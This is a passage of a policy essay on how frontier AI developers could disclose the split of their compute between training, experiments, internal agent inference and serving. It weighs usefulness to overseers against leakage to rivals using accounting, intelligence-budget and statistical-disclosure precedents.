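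Given METR's finding, an overseer who followed only training compute would have missed most of the acceleration, so figures on agents are worth having. But staff reported a twelvefold gain while progress rose only twofold, and a rival that estimated OpenAI's pace from its spending on agents could be wrong by at least as much. Readers still use such findings to predict dates. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a "naive extrapolation" of METR's result puts full recursive self-improvement possibly less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks.

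### What rivals already knew about March 2028

OpenAI's rivals could learn its timetable without these calculations. Jungco reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. According to the September report, OpenAI met the first goal, by its own measurements, and is making strong progress towards the second. The spending figures can't provide a better estimate than March 2028, because the projected dates vary so much with the starting value.

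The usage figures make OpenAI's March 2028 goal more credible. A rival that had dismissed the goal as publicity could see that OpenAI's staff were using agents heavily and that the company was willing to pay for it. Some doubt is still reasonable, because OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, a post about what businesses can do with its products. A company that sells agents benefits from showing how much its own staff rely on them.

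A survey in the November update may be of more practical use to a competitor. OpenAI asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. By the earlier estimate, the agents probably used well under a tenth of research compute. If staff value the agents at 30% of their team's compute, a rival that limits its own researchers' use of agents has a good reason to stop. However, the employees were answering hypothetical questions.

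An overseer judging whether March 2028 is realistic would learn more from what people still do. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. According to the Russian report, researchers on post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pre-training specialists had developed ideas jointly with OpenAI's Codex agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. A change in those answers over the next year would be much better evidence that an automated researcher is approaching than another doubling in spending would be.

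### Anthropic's index and agent count

Anthropic tried to measure the division of work directly. Its R&D Automation Index, published on 17 September, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

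By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges two weaknesses: there is no standard method, and AI systems help judge work that AI systems did.

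The index is closer to what the overseer wants to know than a spending figure is. It doesn't change with token prices, and a rival can't convert it into a number of chips. A rival could learn from it how useful Anthropic's models are for research, but any honest answer to the overseer's question would reveal that too. Its main fault, which the compute metrics share, is that it can rise while people still do the work that determines how fast research moves.

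Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. OpenAI's figures can be converted to the same measure. With 1,000 researchers, 3.1 agent-workdays per person is about 24,800 agent-hours a day, or roughly 1,000 agents running around the clock. Anthropic probably didn't have 30 times as many agents at work. Its count includes agents doing engineering, and may include agents that were waiting for a job to finish. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, or about one decision per agent every 80 seconds. That slow pace suggests the agents spent a lot of time waiting, though long stretches of reasoning could also explain it.

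A count of agents is therefore poor evidence for an overseer, who can't tell from it how much the agents did, and for a rival, who can't estimate their compute without knowing how busy they were. The count is useful mainly as background for Anthropic's monitoring figures, such as the share of decisions its online monitor blocked, one in 47,000.

The same publication reports that about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety work in the week of 13–20 July. For AI-driven research alone, the share was about 12%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* combines the two into a range of 6–12%, but they are shares of different totals. Together they put an upper limit on a figure that Anthropic did not publish, the fraction f of all research compute that went to AI-driven research. Safety work within AI-driven research used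 12% × f of the total, which can't be more than the 6% that all safety work used, so f is at most 50%, or about 57% allowing for rounding.

Based on the prospectus alone, internal inference could have used anywhere from almost no compute to about twice as much as external serving. If the July week was typical, and Anthropic counted compute the same way in both documents, research agents used at most about as much as external serving. That range is still wide, and it depends on safety shares that Anthropic calls conservative. But a rival could rule out the upper half of the original range using two percentages published to show how much compute the company uses for safety.

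### What Anthropic chose to hide

Anthropic's redactions to METR's report give some idea of which facts a developer considers most sensitive. According to Infobae, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the decision, saying that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

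Yet Anthropic let METR publish the 1.9 figure and had volunteered the 26%. Its conduct suggests that rivals learn much less from the level of automation than from its causes. One company's choice is limited evidence, particularly as impressive automation figures may have appealed to investors shortly before its listing. Still, the distinction makes sense, because a percentage doesn't show a rival how to achieve the same automation.

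For these reasons, Anthropic's index is the better model for a disclosure, as long as someone outside the company checks the ratings against the underlying records. OpenAI's ratio of agent-hours to human hours would be a useful addition, since it doesn't change with prices and the company can produce it from usage logs. However, anyone who can guess the headcount and the cost of an agent-hour could use the ratio to estimate the agents' total cost. The dollar percentiles also reveal information about total cost, and they are harder for an overseer to interpret because prices, models and staff habits all affect them.

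OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running and serving models. An overseer can use success rates by type of task to see where research still depends on people, but a rival can also use them to see where OpenAI's agents are weak and where better agents would give it an advantage.

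## Judging what the figures are worth to rivals and intelligence services

Knowing where OpenAI's agents are weak helps a rival only if it can use the knowledge. The same goes for everything outsiders can infer from a compute split. To judge how much a figure leaks, a regulator can ask three questions about each likely reader:

- Would the reader act differently for knowing it?
- Could the reader act in time?
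- Could the reader trust the figure?

A figure that fails on any of these is worth little to the reader, so its value is roughly a product:

value ≈ chance it changes the decision × chance of acting in time × gain from acting

A reader who doubts a figure is less likely to change course because of it, which lowers the figure's value. Suppose a rival would gain $200 million by copying a leader's bet early. If the disclosed split has a one in ten chance of changing the rival's plans, and the rival then has an even chance of moving in time, the split is worth about $10 million to it. These numbers are invented, but they show how a figure can be worth much less than the secret it concerns.

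### Applying the test

The table applies the three questions to three decisions by a rival developer and three by an intelligence service.

| Decision | Most useful figure | Would it change the decision? | Is there time? | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival copies a bet | Pre-training and post-training, reported separately | Yes, unless products already reveal the bet | Usually | High |
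| Rival moves a release | Experiments falling as pre-training rises | Sometimes | Only if the figure is recent | Moderate |
| Rival buys chips | Total compute and future contracts | Yes, but the split adds little | Rarely | High |
| Service estimates timelines | Growth in internal inference | Only if the estimate changes its advice or collection | Yes | High |
| Service chooses what to collect | A sudden change in any category | Yes | Yes | Low |
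| Service advises its government to accelerate | Research share and internal inference | Sometimes | Yes | High, though officials may not insist on it |

A rival's best use of a detailed compute split is to copy the developer's research bets. Hiring specialists and buying training tasks takes months rather than years, so a rival could still benefit from a figure that is a few months old. Rivals learn less from the split once a product has revealed the method, as o1 did for reasoning models.

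A rival that sees a developer start a large training run might bring its own launch forward, but only if it has a model nearly ready. The quickest way to save time may be to cut testing. The rival could also misread the signal, since a developer may change its compute split for reasons unrelated to a launch, as Anthropic did when it delayed training to improve security.

Chips take much longer to get. Going by Anthropic's lead times, a rival that ordered chips after reading a disclosure would probably wait a year or more, unless it paid a premium to rent some sooner. The developer's total compute and its contracts are also a better guide to how much to buy than its split between training and experiments.

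For an intelligence service, the easiest decision to change is what to collect. If a developer's internal inference doubled in a quarter, the service could assign a few more analysts to find out why. A false lead would waste only some of the analysts' time, so the service could act on a figure it wasn't sure of. It would need much more confidence to advise accelerating a national AI programme, because a mistake could waste billions and start a race.

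The test measures what a careful reader would gain from a figure, not the harm the figure might do. Officials who misread a split could accelerate a programme needlessly, even though the figure gave them no useful information.

Nobody has publicly documented an AI developer changing its plans after reading a competitor's compute split, or an intelligence service using one. Claims about how sensitive these figures are, including Chan and colleagues' "High" rating, are expert judgements. The nearest evidence comes from company accounts and intelligence budgets.

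### What companies disclosed when the rules changed

Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. He observes that most earlier theories predicted that firms would disclose everything if they could do so credibly. Investors would take silence as a sign of bad news, so every firm except the worst would gain by disclosing.

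In 1983 the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia modelled disclosure as having a fixed cost, which could include the help that disclosure gives competitors. According to *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), he found that the higher this cost, the better the news must be before a firm will disclose it.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose firms are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and disclosure costs c. If every firm below some threshold t stays silent, investors will value a silent firm at the average, t ÷ 2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

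t − c = t ÷ 2, so t = 2c

Firms worth less than 20 stay silent when the cost is 10, and doubling the cost to 20 raises that threshold to 40.

If AI developers behave the same way, the figures they volunteer will tend to be flattering. Their silence will be hard to interpret, because a developer may be hiding either a valuable secret or a disappointing number. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat secrecy as proof that disclosure would help rivals.

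Accounting researchers could test some of this after SFAS 131, a US rule issued in 1997, changed how companies report on their separate lines of business, or segments. Companies had to report the segments that their managers used. They also had to restate the last year they had reported under the old rule, so Berger and Hann (2003), in *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring*, could compare two accounts of the same year.

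Companies reported more segments and more detail in the new accounts. Analysts and investors already knew some of this information but still changed their expectations when companies published it. Berger and Hann also found that the rule revealed "hidden" information about diversification strategies, which affected share prices and led companies to change their behaviour in ways consistent with better monitoring. *The Effect of SFAS No. 131 on the Cross-Segment Variability of Profits* (Ettredge, 2006) found that reported profits differed more between segments after the change.

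These results suggest that an official compute split would be valuable even if outsiders already had good estimates. They are weaker evidence about leakage because they concern investors and managers rather than competitors using the figures to win business.

*The Impact of the Management Approach on Segment Reporting* contrasts two studies of why companies had hidden the segments. Botosan and Stanford found that the newly revealed segments were in less competitive industries, which fits the idea that companies feared attracting competitors to a profitable business. Berger and Hann found that the segments were underperforming, which suggests that managers were hiding poor results from shareholders.

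An AI developer might withhold its spending on experiments to protect a promising line of research, or to conceal an expensive model that failed. When a developer objects that a figure would help competitors, a regulator should therefore ask which competitor would act differently, how, and by when.

Disclosure may also change how a company allocates its resources. *Segment Disclosure Transparency and Internal Capital Market Efficiency* argues that investors penalise wasteful allocation more heavily once they can see it, so managers are likely to reduce it. That would benefit shareholders, but if investors considered safety research wasteful, publishing the compute split might also push a developer to cut it.

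### The US intelligence budget

The US government publishes the total of its national intelligence budget and keeps nearly all of the breakdown secret. For years, officials argued that even the total was too dangerous to release. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, published totals of $26.6 billion for 1997 and $26.7 billion for 1998, but refused to publish the 1999 total. Steven Aftergood, a researcher on government secrecy, later sued for the 2002 total. In *Declaration of George J. Tenet*, Tenet (2003) told the court that releasing it could cause "serious damage" to national security.

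Tenet argued that nothing reflects a government's intelligence priorities better than its spending on particular activities. He said foreign services could link changes in total spending to individual programmes, then redirect their own resources to counter those programmes. He compared the total to the border of a jigsaw puzzle, which would show them whether they had all the pieces. In his view, publishing it would also spare them the work of finding it out and free analysts for other work against the United States.

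John Pike, an outside analyst of intelligence budgets, rejected the comparison in a reply filed in Aftergood's case. He wrote that the total was just the sum of three budgets that officials had drawn up independently, so it did not give a coherent picture.

Tenet had released the 1998 total because it had risen by less than 0.4%, which he thought was too little for an adversary to link to any programme. This makes sense, but a government that withholds a figure only after a large change reveals the change. An outsider could have taken the 1999 refusal as a sign that spending had changed a lot.

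In 2002 Tenet told Congress that counterterrorism made up nearly 10% of the CIA's budget request. He accepted the risk of disclosing this because he expected the overall total to stay secret, which would limit what an adversary could do with the percentage. His concern was differencing, though he seems to have overstated it. The 10% was a share of the CIA's budget, but Aftergood wanted the total for all intelligence agencies, so an adversary would also have needed the CIA's share of that total to turn the percentage into dollars.

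An acting CIA director fought to withhold budget information that was half a century old, according to History News Network. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* reports that supporters of secrecy also predicted that disclosure could not be limited to the budget total, because officials would have to explain what it included.

Congress required publication of the total in 2007, according to *IC Budget* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The further disclosures that were predicted have not followed. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives the requested total, $81.9 billion, and rules out releasing other classified budget figures. The published totals also reveal much larger changes than the one Tenet considered safe. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence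 Appropriations* reports a 4% fall in 2025, and the total then rose about 6.5% in 2026.

The separate military intelligence budget also has a public total, which the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* puts at $50.0 billion. The request says that releasing this figure endangers no classified activity. This is fairly good evidence that a government can safely publish a total while protecting the details, but it isn't conclusive, because the government would probably keep any resulting damage secret too.

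The Congressional Research Service (2007) describes another argument for openness, which is that after the Soviet Union collapsed, few countries could use spending trends to develop effective countermeasures, and terrorist groups lacked the ability. Tenet had argued that hostile governments could analyse the figures and pass the results on. The argument for openness is weaker for AI, since several well-funded competitors and at least one major foreign government could use a detailed split.

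### What the 2013 leak added

In August 2013 the Washington Post published part of the secret breakdown, which it had obtained from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. According to the Post's story, as reprinted in the Press Herald, the CIA had requested $14.7 billion of a $52.6 billion total. This was far more than outsiders had estimated, and about a third more than the budget of the National Security Agency (NSA), the eavesdropping agency many had assumed was the largest.

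Other figures only confirmed what people already knew. Secrecy News' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013) notes that a recent press estimate had put the NSA's budget at about $10 billion, close to the leaked $10.8 billion. The newer figures included about $2.6 billion for covert action and $387 million for intelligence from open sources. SecurityWeek adds $2.3 billion for human intelligence operations. Counterterrorism took a third of all spending.

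Nobody could have worked out how much the CIA had grown from the budget totals alone. The Hill's *CIA gets growing chunk of $53B ‘black budget’ for intelligence* compares the leak with a breakdown that a congressional committee accidentally published in 1994. The CIA then had $4.8 billion of $43.4 billion, in 2012 dollars, or 11%. By 2013 its share was 28%. If the 1994 total included military intelligence, as Secrecy News' description suggests, a fairer figure for 2013 is about 19%, which adds the $23 billion cost of military programmes to the total. Either way, the CIA's budget had roughly tripled, growing much faster than the total.

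A foreign service would have learned little from the NSA figure, but the CIA figure could have given it reason to strengthen its defences against human spies and covert action. It had good reason to trust the number because the government had prepared the document for Congress. The budget request was about 18 months old, but the agencies planned to keep overall spending roughly level through 2017, so the information was still useful. It is not publicly known whether any service responded.

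Some of the most useful information in the leak was in the text around the numbers, which listed the main targets of US counterintelligence and described five "critical" gaps in what the agencies knew about North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. A compute disclosure could have the same weakness if the developer explains a jump in experiments by naming the project behind it, because the name may reveal more than the jump does.

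### Does visibility encourage racing?

A compute split that reveals no useful technique could still encourage a race if governments and developers react to what they see each other doing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that when competitors announce breakthroughs, other developers feel pressure to respond with their own releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials might accept a risk of losing control of AI of 10% or more if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

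*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural evidence. Participants in a simplified race chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development that carried a risk to themselves. How often they chose the unsafe option depended on their position in the race, their early choices and what their opponents did. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did participants' general attitude to risk.

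This supports the idea that a developer will take more risks if it learns it is behind. But the treatments varied the level of risk, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding the players' positions would have made them more careful. It might not have, because a player who can't see an opponent's position may assume the opponent is ahead.

That possibility is the best argument for disclosure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing games about an AI race, argues that people with only public information probably have a limited or flawed picture of what developers are doing. It suggests making transparency mandatory, even if only government officials see the information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will increase secrecy, so fear and secrecy could reinforce each other.

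Reassurance can also weaken the incentive to race. In a payoff table in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a country whose opponent holds back gets 3 units whether or not it races itself. A country that holds back while its opponent races gets 0. Suppose that racing against a racing opponent brings 1 unit, and that racing always costs 0.2 units in added risk. (These last two numbers are invented.) If p is the probability that the opponent is racing, then:

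net gain from racing = p × 1 − 0.2

The country should race if it thinks p is above 20%. A disclosure that lowers its estimate from 30% to 10% would persuade it to stop, and the reverse change would persuade it to start. Disclosure can therefore calm readers who had overestimated the threat and alarm those who had underestimated it, and the same report can do both. A government that had imagined a fully automated laboratory might be reassured by the estimate that research agents used only about 2% of OpenAI's research compute in August, but alarmed that their implied cost tripled over the next two months.

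People who worry about provocation can reply that nobody knows in advance whether a government's fears are too strong or too weak. A split also covers only the compute a developer reports, so it can't rule out a secret project. Those who favor publishing can answer that rivals already watch each other's products, hiring and chip purchases. On this view, withholding the split would remove only one of the more precise pieces of evidence and leave most of the race visible.

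Both arguments are reasonable, but a compute split on its own probably offers little reassurance. It shows how hard a developer is trying but not what it has found, so the winner of a race keeps its advantage. Winning would be worth less if developers had to share their algorithms or give competitors access to their internal models, but they would also reveal far more than a few percentages, possibly to less careful companies. A split is more likely to reassure rivals that have already agreed to slow down and need a way to check on each other.

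The evidence doesn't settle the matter, because the experiment and the simulation games put people in imagined races, where they had no company or country to lose. A better test would compare developers' chip orders, hiring and release dates before and after a competitor began publishing its split, but so much else changes in AI each quarter that the effect would be hard to isolate.

### Bluffing with a compute split

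A developer can also use a split to mislead readers. Besides skewing its figures for investors and regulators, it could exaggerate its use of research agents to discourage a smaller competitor, or understate it to make rivals complacent. It could report devoting a lot of compute to a line of research it has privately given up, hoping rivals will waste money on it.

The first two bluffs cost little because they only require relabelling, but diverting actual chips is expensive. If Anthropic had devoted 5% of its third-quarter compute to a decoy project, it would have spent about $0.5 billion while it was turning customers away. Readers can therefore trust a figure that records how chips were used more than one that depends on the developer's choice of labels.

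An audit helps readers tell the difference. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is betting heavily on research agents. If the developer is, it will report high internal inference. If it isn't, it will report the same thing anyway with probability b. After a high report, the rival should revise its estimate to:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × b)

If b is 50%, the estimate rises to only 46%. If an audit reduces b to 5%, the estimate rises to 90%. A rival that requires 60% confidence before copying the bet would therefore act only on the audited figure, as would an overseer that requires 60% confidence before ordering an inspection. The audit makes the figure more useful to both of them.

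An honest developer can also use an audit to reassure its competitors. Any developer can claim to have slowed its automated research, so rivals have little reason to believe the claim until someone independent checks the job logs. Withholding figures may also harm a developer more when the figures are reliable. *Discretionary Disclosure* reports another of Verrecchia's results, that firms with more precise information disclose more readily because withholding it does them more harm.

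Auditors can't detect every bluff. They can confirm that a developer used 5% of its chips on a project, but they probably can't tell whether it meant the project as a decoy. But leaving public figures unaudited would be a poor way to limit leakage, because overseers would have unreliable numbers, and an official already worried about falling behind might still act on an alarming figure, even an unaudited one.

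## Choosing coarser categories

A better way to limit leakage is to publish less detail and have an auditor check the full records. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish "normalised or high-level summaries" of how they allocate compute. They think this is feasible because Anthropic already tracks its models' improvement with measures such as "raw compute scaleup", but they don't say which summaries to use. The choice matters because some coarse formats leave out information an overseer needs while still including what a rival wants.

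One way to compare formats is to apply them all to the same developer. This one is invented, and the figures are shares of its total compute:

| Use | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 12% | 6% |
| Mid-training | 3% | 3% |
| Post-training | 15% | 24% |
| Evaluation | 3% | 4% |
| Experiments | 25% | 18% |
| Internal inference | 12% | 25% |
| External serving | 30% | 20% |

Between the two years, internal inference overtakes external serving. An overseer would want to know this because it suggests that agents are taking over research. The developer also halves the share of compute for pre-training and puts much more into post-training, which is the sort of decision a rival would like to copy. The full seven-way split reveals both changes, but a good format would reveal only the first.

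### Merging categories

The simplest alternative is to report only research and serving. In this format, research rises from 70% to 80% and serving falls from 30% to 20%. This hides the bet from a rival, but it also hides the overtaking from an overseer, because a large training run could have caused the same rise in research. For a company that sells shares, the format may also add little to what is already public, since outsiders could already work out the rough balance between research and serving from Anthropic's accounts.

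The categories that IFP proposed for voluntary publication do worse on both tests. They keep pre-training separate, so a rival would see it fall from 12% to 6%. They divide post-training into two lines, which would together rise from 15% to 24% and might even show which type of post-training had grown. The line that contains internal inference, non-training research and development, would rise only from 40% to 47%, which would hide the doubling of internal inference from an overseer. (Mid-training has no obvious place in IFP's list, so these figures leave it out.)

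Four groups work much better:

| Group | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| All training | 30% | 33% |
| Experiments and evaluation | 28% | 22% |
| Internal inference | 12% | 25% |
| External serving | 30% | 20% |

The overseer can see that internal inference has overtaken external serving. The rival sees total training rise by only three points, which gives no hint that the developer has changed how it trains its models.

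The four groups still reveal something about timing, because a fall in experiments alongside a rise in training can signal that a new model is coming. The developer could hide this by merging training, experiments and evaluation into a single "model development" line, whose share falls from 58% to 55%. The overseer would still see the overtaking, so three groups pass both tests and reveal less than four. A separate training line is worth keeping if the developer has promised to limit its training runs, or if the overseer wants to see whether agents are launching more experiments.

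### A single ratio

The overseer's test compares only two of the seven uses, so one number is enough:

ratio = internal inference ÷ external serving

The ratio rises from 0.40 (12 ÷ 30) to 1.25 (25 ÷ 20). Chan and colleagues recommend this comparison for separating automation from company growth, but by itself it provides no information about training.

A fall in serving also raises the ratio. If serving had kept its 30% share in year two, the same internal inference would have given a ratio of 0.83 and would not have overtaken serving. Readers could see the fall in serving from the four groups' shares, but not from the ratio alone.

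A ratio also makes it easier to hide compute. Suppose 6 of the 25 points of internal inference in year two came from generating synthetic data, and the developer relabelled that work as training. The ratio would fall to 0.95 (19 ÷ 20), and no other published number would change. With the four groups, training would rise from 33% to 39%, and an overseer could ask why.

### Bands

A developer can also keep its categories and report each one as a range. This sounds safer than exact figures, but the result depends heavily on where the ranges begin and end. Here are three of the ways to do it:

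| Format | Internal inference in year two | External serving in year two | Overseer sees the overtaking? | Rival sees the bet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven uses, ten-point bands | 20–29% | 20–29% | No | Yes |
| Four groups, ten-point bands | 20–29% | 20–29% | No | No |
| Four groups, five-point bands | 25–29% | 20–24% | Yes | No |

Ten-point bands on all seven uses are the worst choice. Internal inference and serving fall in the same band, so the overseer can't tell which is larger. The rival can see the bet clearly, because pre-training drops from 10–19% to 0–9% and post-training rises from 10–19% to 20–29%.

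The five-point bands barely pass both tests. If internal inference had reached 24% instead of 25%, it would have shared a band with serving, and the overseer could not have seen that it had overtaken serving. A band has to be narrower than the difference the overseer needs to see, or have an edge between the two figures being compared.

It is safer to put the ratio itself into bands, for example below 0.25, 0.25–0.5, 0.5–1, 1–2, and above 2. The invented developer moves from the 0.25–0.5 band to the 1–2 band. Because one band ends at 1, the overseer always learns whether internal inference has overtaken serving, however small the difference.

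Bands reveal the most when a figure moves from one band to the next. If the ratio was below 1 last quarter and above 1 this quarter, and a rival thinks it grows by at most 30% a quarter, the rival can conclude that it is now between 1 and 1.3, a range less than a third as wide as the 1–2 band.

US law offers a precedent for trading detail against precision. The U.S. Code's *Title 50* lets companies that receive secret national security orders publish roughly how many they received. A company can report six separate counts in bands of 500 or 1,000, or combine them into two totals in bands of 250. It can report the totals in bands of 100 if it reports once a year and waits at least a year. The lowest band always starts at zero, so reporting it doesn't reveal whether the company received any orders.

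The law requires each company to use one of these formats, which matters because two formats together can reveal more than either alone. If a company reported 0–499 orders of each type and 0–249 in total for the same period, readers would know it had received fewer than 250 of each type. A developer that published its four groups in wide bands and its ratio in narrow ones would create the same problem.

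### Growth indices

An index shows how much an activity has grown since a base year without giving its size. Suppose the invented developer's total compute doubled between the two years. With year one set to 100, the indices for year two are:

| Activity | Index in year two |
|---|---|
| Internal inference | 417 |
| External serving | 133 |
| All research, including internal inference | 229 |
| Total compute | 200 |

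An overseer can see from the first two lines that the ratio of internal inference to serving roughly tripled, but not whether internal inference overtook serving, because that depends on where each started. An index therefore fails the overseer's test, although it would be a good way to check a promise not to increase some activity. If the developer made that promise in year one, any index above 100 for the activity would show that the developer had broken the promise.

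Indices also hide less than they appear to. If a developer publishes indices for research, serving and total compute, a rival can recover the original split. Let s be research's share in year one:

229 × s + 133 × (1 − s) = 200, so s ≈ 0.70

The rival now knows that research used 70% of compute in year one and can calculate the share for every later year. With four groups instead of two, it would need three later reports to solve for all the shares, provided the groups grew at different rates. Rounding would make its answer less exact. Leaving out the total helps only if outsiders can't get it elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, has published its capacity in gigawatts, which could provide a rough total.

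Publishing indices for internal inference and serving alone would be safer, but one leak could undo the protection. A rival that learned the year-one ratio of 0.40 could multiply it by 417 ÷ 133 to get 1.25, and find the ratio for every other year the same way.

### Threshold notices

A developer could also give the overseer a yes or no answer on whether internal inference exceeded external serving that year. For the invented developer, the answer is no in year one and yes in year two. This is the least a developer can disclose and still pass the overseer's test. A rival would learn that the developer relies heavily on agents, but any honest answer reveals that.

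The disadvantage is that a notice gives no warning that a developer is approaching the threshold. A developer with a ratio of 0.98 sends the same answer as one with 0.10. Several thresholds would solve this, but the notices would then contain the same information as bands.

A developer close to the threshold also has a good reason to adjust its labels. In year two, moving just 3 percentage points from internal inference to serving would leave them at 22% and 23%, changing the answer from yes to no. An auditor should therefore spend more time on the job records when a developer reports being just below the threshold, so at least the auditor needs to see the exact ratio.

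### Recovering what a format hides

The examples so far mostly assume that a rival has only the published figures. In practice, it can also use company accounts, outside estimates and other disclosures for differencing.

Take the single ratio. If the developer's accounts show that serving used 20% of its compute, a rival can calculate:

internal inference = 1.25 × 20% = 25%

everything else = 100% − 20% − 25% = 55%

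The regulator asked for one number, but the rival now has the three-group split. So for a company with detailed accounts, publishing the exact ratio is almost the same decision as publishing three groups. The accounts will often give only an upper limit for serving, as Anthropic's did, in which case the answer is an upper limit too.

A rival can infer more with a second metric. Suppose the accounts show $10 billion in total research and development spending and $2 billion for serving compute. If the developer also reports that 80% of its research spending went on compute (Chan and colleagues' Metric 13), the rival can calculate that research used $8 billion of compute. The ratio puts agents at $2.5 billion, leaving $5.5 billion for training, experiments and evaluation. Chan and colleagues recommend combining their metrics because each has different weaknesses. This is sensible for an overseer,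 but it also helps a rival, so rating each metric's sensitivity on its own can produce ratings that are too low.

Differencing can also expose the change of strategy that the four groups were meant to hide. If the developer publishes its models' weights, outsiders may be able to estimate its pre-training compute from the models' size and the amount of training data. Suppose a rival correctly estimates that pre-training took 12% of total compute in year one and 6% in year two. Subtracting these figures from the training group's share leaves 18% and then 27% for mid-training and post-training, so the rival can see that the developer shifted its training compute toward these later stages.

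Even a poor estimate might be good enough for the rival. If its assumptions about price and utilisation made both estimates too low or too high by a factor of two, it would still find that the rest of training had grown by between 6 and 15 points. Merging training with experiments and evaluation would protect the developer better. The rival would still know that pre-training had shrunk, but couldn't tell how much of the remainder was post-training. Four groups are therefore safest for a developer whose pre-training compute outsiders can't estimate well.

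Inconsistent definitions can also reveal figures that no regulator published. Suppose one regulator counts synthetic data as internal inference and another counts it as training. The first publishes 25% for internal inference and 33% for training, while the second publishes 19% and 39%. Readers can subtract one report from the other to learn that synthetic data used 6% of compute. The two regulators would also disagree about whether internal inference had overtaken serving.

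Readers can combine several coarse figures to estimate each one more precisely. Developers can use the EU's *Model Documentation Form* to meet their duties under the AI Act. The version for the AI Office gives a model's training compute to at least two significant figures. The version for national authorities gives only the order of magnitude of compute, along with the amount of training data to at least one significant figure and a range for the number of parameters.

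Suppose a national authority receives these figures for a text model:

- training compute of 10²⁴ FLOP, meaning anything from 10²⁴ up to 10²⁵
- 1 × 10¹³ tokens of training data, meaning 9.5 to 15 trillion
- 100–500 billion parameters

If the model uses all its parameters for every token, the rule of thumb 6 × parameters × tokens gives a minimum of 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The authority now knows the compute to within a factor of two instead of ten. It can also rule out any model larger than about 175 billion parameters, because training one would take more than 10²⁵ FLOP even with the least possible data. This calculation assumes that pre-training accounts for nearly all the training compute, which is less likely for newer models.

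The authority has to keep these figures confidential, but a developer might publish them. The EU's code of practice, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, encourages companies to consider making some or all of this documentation public. A developer that did so would need to check the figures together, because each could seem harmless alone.

### Remedies from official statistics

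Government statisticians have dealt with differencing for a long time. They publish industry tables that a company might use to work out a competitor's sales, and they have methods for preventing this without withholding the whole table. *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for British officials, gives an example in which one table covers every business in an industry and another covers all but one. Subtracting the second from the first reveals the missing company's turnover.

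The usual first step is to merge categories. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) recommends trying this before anything else, while considering what users need from the data. For a compute split, that means deciding which comparison the overseer needs and merging everything else. Anyone who sees only the published version can't recover the merged detail, so they couldn't use a figure for "all training" to answer a later question about post-training.

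Withholding individual figures works badly for a compute split, although it is the most popular method for business statistics, according to sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*. If a developer published the shares for six of its seven uses, anyone could subtract them from 100% to get the seventh. If it withheld the shares for both pre-training and post-training, readers could still calculate their combined share, 30% in year two, so the developer might as well merge the two categories.

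The problem gets worse when a table has totals in two directions. Suppose a developer publishes its compute by use for each half of the year, with annual totals, and wants to hide pre-training in the second half. Readers could recover the figure from the other uses in that half or from pre-training in the first half. To stop them, the developer would also have to hide:

- another use in the second half, such as post-training
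- pre-training in the first half
- post-training in the first half

This is why the Government Analysis Function warns that protecting one figure can require withholding up to three others. It suggests asking businesses for written consent to publish the most important figures, which could also work for developers that have already disclosed a figure themselves. A regulator should decide in advance which lines it will always withhold, because withholding one only after it changes would draw attention to the change.

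Rounding keeps more of the table. Rounding the year-two shares of all seven uses to the nearest five gives 5, 5, 25, 5, 20, 25 and 20, which add up to 105. Statisticians avoid this with controlled rounding, which moves some figures to a different multiple so that they add up to the correct total. Here, rounding mid-training down to zero brings the total to 100. The British guidance recommends this method for counts of businesses rather than for amounts of money, but the arithmetic is the same for percentages.

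Applied to the four groups, controlled rounding gives:

| Group | Year one, exact | Year one, rounded | Year two, exact | Year two, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
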